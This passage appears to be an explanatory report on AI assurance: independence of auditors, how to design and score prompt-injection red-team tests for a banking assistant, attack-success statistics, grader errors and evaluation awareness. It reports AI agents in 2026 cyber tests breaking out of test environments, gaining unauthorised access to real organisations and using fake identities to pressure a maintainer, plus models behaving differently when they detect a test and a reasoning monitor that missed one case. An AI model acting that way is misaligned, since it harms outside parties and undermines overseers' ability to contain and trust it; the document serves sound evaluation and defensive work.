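Both critics have a commercial interest in the rules they want. Desai discloses in her article that she runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and established audit firms would meet a formal standard more easily than most newcomers. Their argument isn't wrong for that reason, but their interest is a reason to look closely at who would write the standard. A standard modelled on financial auditing could admit firms that are good at examining records and exclude small research groups that know how to attack a model. Desai accepts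 that AI assurance needs both kinds of expertise and that neither qualifies someone to assess everything.

The six companies have until the end of the year to hire auditors, so they will probably choose them before anyone has decided what qualifications an auditor needs.

### Comparing the remedies

The main proposals change different powers, and each leaves some with the developer.

| Remedy | What it changes | What the developer still controls |
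|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Who is eligible to do the work | Choice among accredited firms, payment, scope |
| An overseer of auditors | Who is eligible, and what happens to those who do poor work | Choice and payment |
| Rotation and cooling-off periods | How long an evaluator stays, and when its staff may join the developer | Choice of the next evaluator, payment |
| Assignment and payment from a pool | Selection and payment | Access and redaction, unless other rules cover them |
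| Payment through an insurer | Payment, and possibly selection and scope | Choice of insurer, and perhaps whether to insure |

Accreditation can keep out incompetent firms, but it protects poorly against conflicts of interest. The Gujarat auditors were officially certified when they falsely reported compliance.

An overseer can go further by inspecting auditors' work and punishing auditors who do it badly. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 placed the auditors of public companies under a private non-profit body that decides who may perform audits, conducts investigations and sets fines. Companies continued to hire and pay their auditors. An overseer for AI would need staff who could recognise a poor evaluation, and it would have to hire them from the same small group of experts as the evaluators.

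Rotation limits how close an evaluator can get to a client, but a firm that hopes for work from other clients still benefits from a reputation for leniency. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reporting. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported mandatory rotation for company auditors, but it did not become law. Rotation would be especially disruptive for embedded evaluators, who need time to learn a developer's systems.

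A cooling-off period temporarily bars evaluators from working for a developer they have assessed. Charnock and colleagues suggest such periods mainly to protect developers' secrets, but they could also protect independence by reducing the temptation to go easy on a possible future employer. However, some skilled people would turn down evaluation work if it closed off other jobs.

Assigning validators to developers and paying them from a pool is the best-supported approach, although it was tested in Gujarat together with repeat checks and pay for accuracy. Anthropic has proposed a similar system. According to The Decoder, its framework for regulation would require large developers to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, and would use ratings and assignment to stop them from shopping for a lenient one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, includes auditing and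 embedded evaluators among his principles for legislation. Developers could pay into the pool through a levy. Because there are so few evaluators, a public body could match them to developers by expertise and use random selection only for the repeat checks.

Validators could instead be paid through an insurer. An insurer that must pay for the damage a model causes loses money if its evaluator is too lenient, so it has a reason to want an accurate evaluation. But this incentive extends only to losses the policy covers. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer has no financial reason to distinguish a $1 billion disaster from a $100 billion one. Developers could also choose the insurer with the least demanding evaluator, which would bring back the problem of validators being selected for leniency. The Gujarat experiment did not test this arrangement.

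## How attack scenarios are designed and run

An attack test is hard to interpret unless the testers settle the scenario beforehand, no matter who chooses and pays them. Otherwise they can pick easy attacks, stop early or change the goal after seeing the results.

Suppose the bank that bought a language model now wants to turn it into an assistant that can read a customer's accounts and incoming messages and start payments. A customer could ask it to pay an electricity bill that has just arrived. But anyone can send the customer a message, and a fraudster could hide text in one, hoping the assistant will treat it as an instruction.

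### What to protect and who might attack

The bank starts by identifying what it has to protect. Majumdar and colleagues recommend that a team state at the outset what a system should do and what it must not do. This assistant must never send money the customer did not ask to send or reveal the customer's account details to anyone else.

*Declare and Justify* (2024) describes the same order for tests of dangerous capabilities, in which testers first assess how a system could cause harm and then design tasks that stand in for those harms. A ready-made set of hostile questions would be easier to start from and might show whether the assistant will explain how to make a weapon, but it would not test how the assistant handles payments. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) make this point with a banking chatbot in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance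 and Security*. They argue that the attack success rate (the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal) can mislead unless the attacks concern banking.

Next, the bank lists plausible attackers. A fraudster may only be able to send messages, while a dishonest customer can talk to the assistant directly and an employee might be able to change its instructions. Because their access differs, each needs a separate scenario. The bank begins with the fraudster, since sending a message costs almost nothing and needs no inside help.

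Two public catalogues can help the bank spot attacks it has overlooked. One is the taxonomy of attacks on AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published the current edition in 2025. The taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attacker interferes, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. For generative AI, the goals are to stop the system working, corrupt its output, extract private information or get round restrictions on harmful use. NIST calls the fraudster's approach indirect prompt injection because the attacker plants instructions in material the system reads, rather than giving them to the system directly.

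The other catalogue, ATLAS, comes from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. ATLAS lists the steps attackers take against AI systems, from early research to the final damage, with case studies from real incidents and demonstrations. The bank can use it to check whether a scenario skips a step. Neither catalogue shows which attacks the bank's own customers are likely to face, and both are weakest on methods nobody has reported yet.

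### The scenario sheet

The bank then writes the scenario down on one sheet, which the testers and the assistant's builders both agree to before the test starts.

| Item | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
| Protected | Customers' money and account details |
| Attacker | A fraudster outside the bank with ordinary computer skills |
| Goal | A payment to the fraudster that the customer did not request |
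| Route | Text hidden in a message that the customer asks the assistant to handle |
| Access | Can send messages and practise on an ordinary account; cannot see the assistant's instructions or internals |
| Effort | Four testers for ten working days, plus an automated tool |
| System tested | The launch version with all its safeguards, including customer approval for payments above $100 |
| Success | The test payment system accepts the payment |
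| Near miss | The assistant drafts the payment, but the customer has to refuse it |
| Surroundings | Invented customers and money; no connection to real accounts or the internet |
| Stop rule | Any contact with a real system ends the test |

The testers' access affects the result as much as their skill does. If they could read the assistant's instructions, the search would go faster, but the bank would learn less about an outsider's chances. If they could not practise at all, they would be weaker than a real fraudster, who can open an account and experiment for months. The bank could run a second test with more access to find out how much its security depends on keeping the instructions secret.

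### The attempt budget and the acceptance threshold

The testers will write 300 messages, and the automated tool will generate another 2,000. Since the assistant may respond differently each time, they will try each message five times, for a total of 11,500 attempts.

The bank sets three conditions for passing:

- the test payment system accepts none of the fraudster's payments
- there are no more than 10 near misses
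- the assistant still completes at least 970 of 1,000 ordinary requests

The limit on near misses is there because some real customers approve payments out of habit. Without the last condition, the bank could pass with an assistant that refuses every payment. The bank has to set all three numbers before the test, because a team close to launch could easily persuade itself that a few successes in 11,500 attempts is close enough to none.

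### Human and automated attacks

People and programs are good at different parts of red teaming. According to Srivastava and colleagues, manual red teaming is slow, expensive and inconsistent, while automated attacks can test far more cases but still need human oversight. For example, a person may notice that the assistant treats bills differently from personal messages and think of a way to exploit that. A program can then produce hundreds of variations overnight.

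The bank therefore has its testers work alone for the first week. The tool varies their most promising messages over the weekend, and the testers spend the second week following up on what it finds. This also reduces the risk that the tool will use up its budget on 2,000 versions of the same unpromising message.

### Scoring, fixing and retesting

Suppose two of the human messages succeed, one on three of its five tries and the other on one. One of the automated messages succeeds once. All five payments are below $100, so the customer never has to approve them. There are also 38 near misses.

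Five of the 11,500 attempts succeeded, a rate of 0.04 per cent. Three of the 2,300 messages worked at least once, a rate of 0.13 per cent. Among the human messages alone, the rate is 0.67 per cent. All three figures are correct, so testers have to state which one they are reporting. The assistant fails on any of them because the bank's limit was zero.

These successes are easy to score because the payment system's records show them. Someone has to read the exchange to score subtler outcomes, such as a misleading summary of a bill. Tests of agents can produce records too long to read in full. AISI has released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the record.

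The bank grades severity by the damage a weakness could do at scale. Each successful attack takes $90, and a fraudster could send the most reliable message to 100,000 customers. If a tenth of them asked the assistant to handle it and the attack worked three times in five, the fraudster would collect 6,000 payments worth $540,000, so the bank rates this weakness critical. It rates the near misses medium because a customer still has a chance to stop each payment.

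The first fix bars the assistant from making payments prompted by incoming messages. It stops every attack, but the assistant completes only 925 ordinary requests because customers can no longer ask it to pay a new bill. For its second fix, the bank uses software outside the model to let the assistant pay only people the customer has paid before and companies on a register of approved billers. Customers have to enter any other payee themselves.

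To test the second fix, the testers rerun the three successful messages 50 times each. They then use the full budget again on new messages, knowing how the fix works. Repeating only the old messages wouldn't show whether the bank had removed the weakness or just blocked those messages. This time the testers get no accepted payments or near misses, and the assistant completes 978 ordinary requests. It passes, but testing it against a fraudster who could get onto the billers' register would need a different scenario.

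Majumdar and colleagues warn that red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless an organisation tracks and fixes the problems it finds, then checks that the fixes cause no new ones. The bank's first fix illustrates the need to check for new problems.

### British guidance and the AIUC-1 standard

AISI's 2025 principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse cover cases where the user is the attacker, unlike the bank's scenario, where the user is the victim. The principles have five steps. A developer states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it is considering, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans how to reassess them after release, and justifies its conclusion that all this is enough.

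This is close to the bank's procedure but puts more emphasis on what happens after launch. A budget that was realistic in January may be too small by June if attackers have found better tools. The principles let the developer decide how much protection is enough, so two developers could both follow them and accept very different levels of risk.

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for them. It covers security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and effects on society. A company seeking certification needs an outside audit and must have its agent tested at least quarterly, including with adversarial inputs. Frequent testing suits products whose underlying model may change several times a year. Buyers can learn little about a particular agent from its certificate unless they can see which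 scenarios the testers ran. For example, the agent may have resisted offensive questions all year but never been tested with a fraudulent bill.

### Threat-led penetration testing in finance

Banks already undergo more formal attack tests of their computer systems, in which the testers imitate real criminals or hostile states. The Bank of England introduced its scheme, CBEST, in 2014. The European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks followed with a common framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018.

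The schemes give each participant a fixed role. A threat intelligence provider studies who might attack this particular institution and how. Specialist testers turn that research into attacks on the live systems. A small control team inside the bank manages the exercise, while the staff who defend the systems do not know it is happening. Supervisors take part from planning through to repairs. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal account, so they can test the defences further in.

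The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial institutions selected by the authorities to run these tests, normally at least every three years. The authority must validate the scope, and the active attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks. The most significant banks must use outside testers. Other institutions may use their own staff under certain conditions, but must use outside testers for every third test.

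| Decision | Threat-led testing in finance | Testing of frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The institution proposes it; supervisors review it | The developer often sets it or negotiates it with the evaluator |
| Likely attackers | An outside intelligence provider identifies them | The developer or evaluator usually chooses them |
| Who knows about the test | A control team, but not the defenders | Usually the staff responsible for the model |
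| Target | Live systems | Usually a model in a test environment |
| Repairs | The institution agrees a plan and supervisors see it | The developer decides, unless it has promised otherwise |

The biggest advantage of the financial schemes is that an institution cannot quietly exclude its weakest system from the test. The schemes also test whether defenders notice an attack, which is impossible when the defenders know about the test. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced assessments as an option for evaluators embedded in AI companies, and these could provide some of the same benefits.

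AI developers could not copy the schemes unchanged. One test every three years is far too infrequent for models that developers replace within months, and there is much less intelligence on how criminals attack AI agents than on how they attack banks. The financial tests also have no pass mark. They end in a list of repairs, which helps improve a bank but does not settle whether a new product is ready to launch. The bank still needs the threshold on its scenario sheet to decide that.

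### Containment as part of the design

Containment means preventing a test from affecting anything outside it. In the bank's test, the main danger is a mistake in the setup, such as a copied payment system that can still move real money. Before the first attack, someone who did not build the test environment should try to reach a real account and the internet from inside it. Someone with the authority to stop the test must also watch it as it runs.

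Containment matters even more when the model is the attacker. Developers measure a model's cyber ability by asking it to break into practice systems, often with some of its safeguards turned off. Unlike a human tester, the model may not detect where the exercise ends, and it can keep trying for hours. In 2026, several such tests affected real organisations.

### Tests that reached outside systems in 2026

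The July break-in at Hugging Face began during a cybersecurity test in which OpenAI had meant to keep its agents off the internet. While looking for answers to the test, the agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) calls the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited.

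One warning came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. Another came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to the cyber test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A clear stop rule might have ended the test at that point. OpenAI took the affected service offline on 5 July, rebuilt it, and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

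The difficulty of the test probably contributed, because the agents had strong reasons to keep searching and no good way to give up. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed during the incident.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published harmful software that 15 real systems installed. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the access.

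Irregular, an outside contractor, had built the test environment. In its instructions, Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left it on. The instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits. A later search found a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

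Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) reports that Meta blamed an error by its testing partner. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports that this partner was also Irregular and that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, made changes to the other company's internal systems. Google later confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during a test run by Irregular in May. Willison (2026) quotes a report that Gemini stopped each time it determined that the company was real.

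The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AISI covers 122 runs of a cyber test with seven models. AISI had deliberately left internet access on so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the agents had failed only narrowly, because a person was vigilant.

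In some runs, a mistake in AISI's instructions made the task seem impossible to complete without going out of bounds. The mistake cannot fully explain the agents' misbehavior, because they also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents not to target real people, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction.

The incidents also tested, by accident, how quickly each organisation detected problems. AISI noticed the problem after about three days and contained it within roughly an hour. OpenAI's alert came 11 days after the agents got back onto the internet. Anthropic took more than six months to find its earliest case.

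### What developers and testers changed

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had written that they were in a simulation, but it later withdrew that reading. When Anthropic (2026) replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Telling a model that its environment is simulated is therefore a poor substitute for making sure that it is, and may make matters worse by giving the model a reason to dismiss signs of real harm.

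The incident also exposed a weakness in one of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning after a run. It would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Another set of monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour.

Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It has also added a deliberately faulty exercise, based on an earlier accident, to its pre-release tests. The model can win the exercise only by going out of bounds, and it passes the test if it stops instead.

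OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in tests or reinforcement learning. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the June test would probably not have continued. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also describes new offline test environments. The company had its strongest models attack these environments to look for ways out.

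AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October 2026, when it published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring, revised how it designs tests, and resumed most of the paused ones. Testers must now justify internet access each time and check that the agent can solve the task by the intended route. The Australian government has also published guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*.

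Tighter containment can make a test understate the danger, because a model without internet access may do worse than a real attacker who has it. Testers can make the test more realistic by putting copies of common tools and websites inside the closed environment. In finance, testers attack live systems, but they are people who know the agreed limits and are accountable for crossing them.

It is also unclear who should decide that a test is safe enough to run. In August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned in a letter how Meta authorises reduced safeguards during testing. In the financial schemes, a control team and a supervisor review the plan before the attack begins. For AI models, the developer and its contractor usually decide this between themselves, and in Anthropic's case both were mistaken about whether the internet was off. An independent check of the test environment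 would have taken far less work than searching 481 million records afterwards.

AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The bank can apply this rule by making sure its test payment system cannot move real money, even if every safeguard in the assistant fails.

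## What attack-test results can and cannot show

An attack test produces a count of successful attacks, which is often zero for a system close to launch. That is good news, but the real failure rate could still be well above zero. Running more attempts narrows this statistical uncertainty but doesn't correct for weak attackers, unreliable graders or a model that detects that it is being tested.

### What 300 clean trials mean

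If a system fails in 1 per cent of trials and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 trials in a row without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A system with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to produce such a run, so a tester who sees 300 trials without a failure can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent.

For other numbers of trials, the upper bound on the failure rate p is the value that makes the chance of n clean trials, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

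The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents running Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. That is a strong result, but by the rule of three, attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3 per cent of similar scenarios. At that rate, dozens of attacks could succeed against an agent that visits thousands of hostile pages.

Rare failures need far more trials:

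| True failure rate | Trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Chance that 300 trials miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 99.97% |

Charnock and colleagues warn that limits on how fast evaluators can query a public model may prevent them from getting statistically significant results. An evaluator limited to 1,000 requests a day would need a month to look for a failure that occurs once in 10,000 requests.

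A system can also pass every test by luck. If a developer tests 20 versions of a system 300 times each, and every version fails 1 per cent of the time, the developer can expect about one version to pass every test. Readers need to know about the other 19 versions to interpret that result.

### What repeated attempts do

An attacker needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A 1 per cent chance per attempt becomes about 10 per cent over ten attempts and 63 per cent over 100.

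Attackers may be able to get a harmful answer by repeating a request without changing its wording. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent five small open models 313 harmful requests without disguising them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when asked each one once, and to 74 per cent at least once when asked each one 10,000 times.

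An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts and the counting rule. *The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts counting a request as a successful attack if any attempt works with counting it only if every attempt works. If each of five attempts has a 50 per cent chance of working, the first rule gives a success rate of 97 per cent and the second gives 3 per cent.

### When attempts are not independent

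The formula for repeated attempts overstates the danger when some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If an attack always works in five scenarios out of 100 and never works in the rest, its success rate is 5 per cent whether it is tried once or 100 times in each scenario, but the formula predicts more than 99 per cent after 100 attempts.

Real systems fall in between. In tests by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The formula predicts 38 per cent for ten attempts and 99 per cent for 100.

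In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) give each request its own probability instead of using a single one for all requests. They assume these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. The share of requests for which all N attempts fail then shrinks roughly in proportion to N⁻ᵅ, where testers estimate α from a small test. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

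In the Opus 4.5 results, the share of attacks that failed fell from 66 per cent after ten attempts to 37 per cent after 100. If it fell by the same proportion again, about 21 per cent would fail after 1,000 attempts. Some attacks also gain more from repeated attempts than others. Feng and colleagues found that one method was worse than another on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth, so a one-attempt test can rank attacks wrongly.

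Clean results are also less informative when the attempts are not independent. The bank's 11,500 clean attempts on its payment assistant came from only 2,300 messages, so the upper bound is nearer 0.13 per cent than 0.03 per cent. If most of the automated messages were variations on a few ideas, even 0.13 per cent is too low.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Since nobody can run a billion trials before launch, some researchers try to forecast rare failures from near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a method with four steps:

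1. For each test request, estimate the probability p that the model gives a harmful answer, even if it usually refuses.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot them against the logarithm of how rare each score is among the test requests.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to the rarity that matters after launch, such as the riskiest request in 100,000.

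Testers can estimate the chance of at least one harmful answer in n requests as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the chance that request i produces one. This can be high even if no single request is very risky. If each of 10,000 requests has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent.

Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, and 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful for deciding where to look harder, but the margin is wide for a release decision, because a forecast of 1 per cent could mean a true value anywhere from 0.1 to 10 per cent.

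For the first step, testers may need thousands of answers to measure one small probability. Angell and colleagues reduced this number by altering a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correcting for the change. If the altered copy is 1,000 times as likely to give a particular harmful answer, each occurrence of that answer counts as one thousandth. This method took a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as ordinary testing, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators rarely get.

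The forecasts also assume that the highest scores will keep following the straight line and that the test includes the kinds of request that will turn out to be riskiest. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real user messages marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all 11 models. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, a forecast for 2,050 messages based on 250 was about 60 times too low.

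Small changes in wording can make the second assumption false. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword the harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer harmfully rose from about one in a million to 19 per cent. Testing only the original wording would not have revealed this.

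Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast. On the toxic messages, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about three. They acknowledge that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, so testers would need separate checks. Forecasting is most useful for predicting failures with ordinary users, whose future requests resemble their past ones. It is much weaker against attackers, who look for the kinds of request that the test left out. Jones and colleagues did not test it against attackers who adapt.

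### Attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used attacks tailored to each defence to get past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. In results from 2026, newer models resisted attacks better but still failed often.

The browser-agent benchmark *BrowseSafe++* (2026) compared fixed and adapted attacks on seven agents, using 1,024 tasks and up to 64 attempts per task. The original attacks succeeded on 0.5 to 4 per cent of tasks. After the attacker revised them in response to failures, they succeeded on 31 per cent of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65 per cent against GPT-5.5 and 79 to 95 per cent against the other five agents.

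Some of that increase comes from having 64 attempts instead of one. For Kimi K2, a Chinese model, the success rate rose from 0.6 to 95 per cent. Repeating the original attacks independently 64 times would have raised it to only about 32 per cent, so adaptation must explain most of the rise. For Sonnet 5, repetition alone could explain the whole increase.

The fixed attacks also gave a misleading ranking of the agents. Kimi K2 had one of the lowest attack success rates under fixed attacks and the highest under adapted ones. A low success rate for fixed attacks may not even be due to the defence. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3 per cent of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, so any defence tested on it would have looked excellent. Testers can catch this by running the same attacks with the defence switched off.

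Fixed attacks mostly measure whether a system resists methods that its developers already know about. In tests by the Italian research institute AI4I (2026), fixed attacks succeeded in at most 0.2 per cent of about 50,000 attempts against each frontier model. Nearly all confirmed successes came from attacks that another model rewrote after each refusal, and these usually succeeded within one or two rewrites.

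A larger budget helps some attackers more than others. In November, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reported that the most robust model it tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87 per cent of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times and 66 per cent at the maximum budget.

A long run without failures can also mislead when the attacker learns from each round. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), the strongest defences that relied on the model itself held for 247 to 277 rounds, then failed almost completely. A tester who stopped after 247 rounds without a failure and applied the rule of three would have put the failure rate below about 1.2 per cent. The rule did not apply because the attacker used each round to improve the next.

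Defences outside the model have done better. In the same experiments, software that checked the model's output before releasing it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which restricts what an agent can do with its tools. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and an adaptive attack did no better, succeeding 2.6 per cent of the time. The paper calls this evidence suggestive rather than conclusive, since it comes from one hand-made attack. But there is good reason to expect the advantage to last, because persuading a model to misuse a tool achieves little if separate software blocks the action.

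### Scenarios that differ from real use

An attack-test result from one setting can be badly wrong for another. VentureBeat reports that a prompt injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 57 per cent of the time, even with safeguards on. Someone who saw only the coding result might wrongly conclude that the model was safe to use as a desktop assistant.

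Wording also affects the results of milder tests. AISI tested whether 17 text models would admit to being AI when people asked. The phrasing of the question explained 26 to 37 per cent of the variation in their responses, while the choice of model explained only 10 to 18 per cent. The result of a test that uses only one style of question could therefore depend more on the phrasing than on the model.

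Even an exact repeat of an attack test may give a different success rate, because models' answers vary. Srivastava and colleagues note that an attack success rate describes one session and may not be reproducible, and suggest using several runs to establish a typical value.

### Mistakes by automated graders

Testers often use another AI model to decide whether an attack worked. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four automated graders with human judgements of 596 answers. One purpose-built grader caught 97 per cent of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. The other three graders, all general chat models, caught between 6 and 65 per cent. The same answers could therefore produce very different attack success rates depending on the grader.

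A clean result is weaker evidence if the grader misses failures. If the grader catches a share r of real failures, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3/(n × r). With 300 trials, the bound rises from 1 to 1.5 per cent if the grader catches 65 per cent of failures. If it catches only 6 per cent, the bound rises to about 17 per cent, which makes a perfect score almost worthless as evidence.

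False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 answers are harmful and a grader wrongly flags 1 per cent of the safe ones. It will raise about 100 false alarms, making the failure rate look 11 times as high as it is.

Researchers disagree about how unreliable automated graders are. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested graders on 6,442 answers that people had checked, and found that in attack tests they did only slightly better than chance on average and overstated attackers' success. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports that one grader agreed with people on 103 of 132 clear cases, or 78 per cent, in a sample that deliberately included many disputed answers. These figures come from different models, attacks and samples, so they can't be used as the error rate for another test. Testers have to check their own grader, including on answers it marked safe,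 or define success as something software can record, such as a completed payment.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model detects a test and behaves differently because of it. This biases the results, and unlike random error, the bias does not shrink with more trials. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the evaluators, "I think you're testing me" (Fortune, 2025).

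Some experiments suggest that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour, although recognition alone does not prove that it did. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning. Covert misbehaviour increased when they removed remarks about being tested and decreased when they inserted them. The edits may not have removed all of the model's awareness, so the experiment could understate the effect.

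Models can also detect that a conversation is staged. Testers sometimes write part of the model's side of a conversation to see how the model continues. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, recognised 9 to 35 per cent of planted passages that went against its preferences. Models often returned to their usual behaviour without mentioning that the text was not theirs.

A study from August 2026 by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, examined a related effect, in which a model responds to who the user is. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *User awareness in frontier models*, gave Claude 280 user identities, divided equally among well-known people in AI, invented people at the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the general public. The identity appeared in the user's email address, folder name and stored notes. The tasks stayed the same:

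- predicting what the model itself would do in an ethical dilemma
- estimating its chance of solving a hard problem
- grading another answer
- responding to requests that might or might not be harmful

The average effects were small. Compared with the general public, well-known people in AI lowered Claude's confidence in its predicted actions by 1.4 percentage points, its estimated chance of solving hard problems by 1.5 percentage points, and the grades it gave by 0.11 points out of 10. The share of ethical dilemmas in which Claude reasoned before answering was 4 percentage points higher.

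Some individuals had much larger effects. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, Claude's confidence fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. For another well-known researcher, suspicion rose by 14 points. Average rates of outright refusal hardly changed. In a smaller comparison of 24 models from six families, 22 were less confident with Askell than with an ordinary user, and the difference was statistically significant for 16 of them.

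This is good evidence that models react to clues about their audience, but it doesn't directly measure how they behave in attack tests. The researchers mostly measured models' answers to fixed questions, and they deliberately chose many safety researchers. The direction of the bias also varies, since a model may help a tester it treats as trustworthy more readily than it would help a stranger.

Claude mentioned being tested in only 1.5 per cent of the main trials and mentioned the user's identity in 0.84 per cent. Newer models generally mentioned these things less often than older ones, but their behaviour still changed. A tester who finds no mention of a test in a model's reasoning therefore cannot conclude that the model did not detect it.

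### Staged tests or samples of real use

Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, concludes that testers cannot rely on staged environments alone. He told Krywko that they also need to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Sampling real use also captures the actual mix of requests, settings and users, which staged tests can only approximate.

Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, is not convinced by sampling random interactions, because it does not help people anticipate new problems. Sampling also finds rare attacks slowly, since almost all conversations are harmless, and it raises privacy questions that testing with invented customers does not.

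Steinhardt's objection is decisive for a first release, since a dangerous capability may cause harm before anyone samples it. But Chiodo is right that staged tests need a check from outside. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past use or a small trial release, and updating forecasts as real requests come in. If failures are much more common in real use than in the staged test, the test was unrealistic and the developer should trust its other results less.

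### How to word a result

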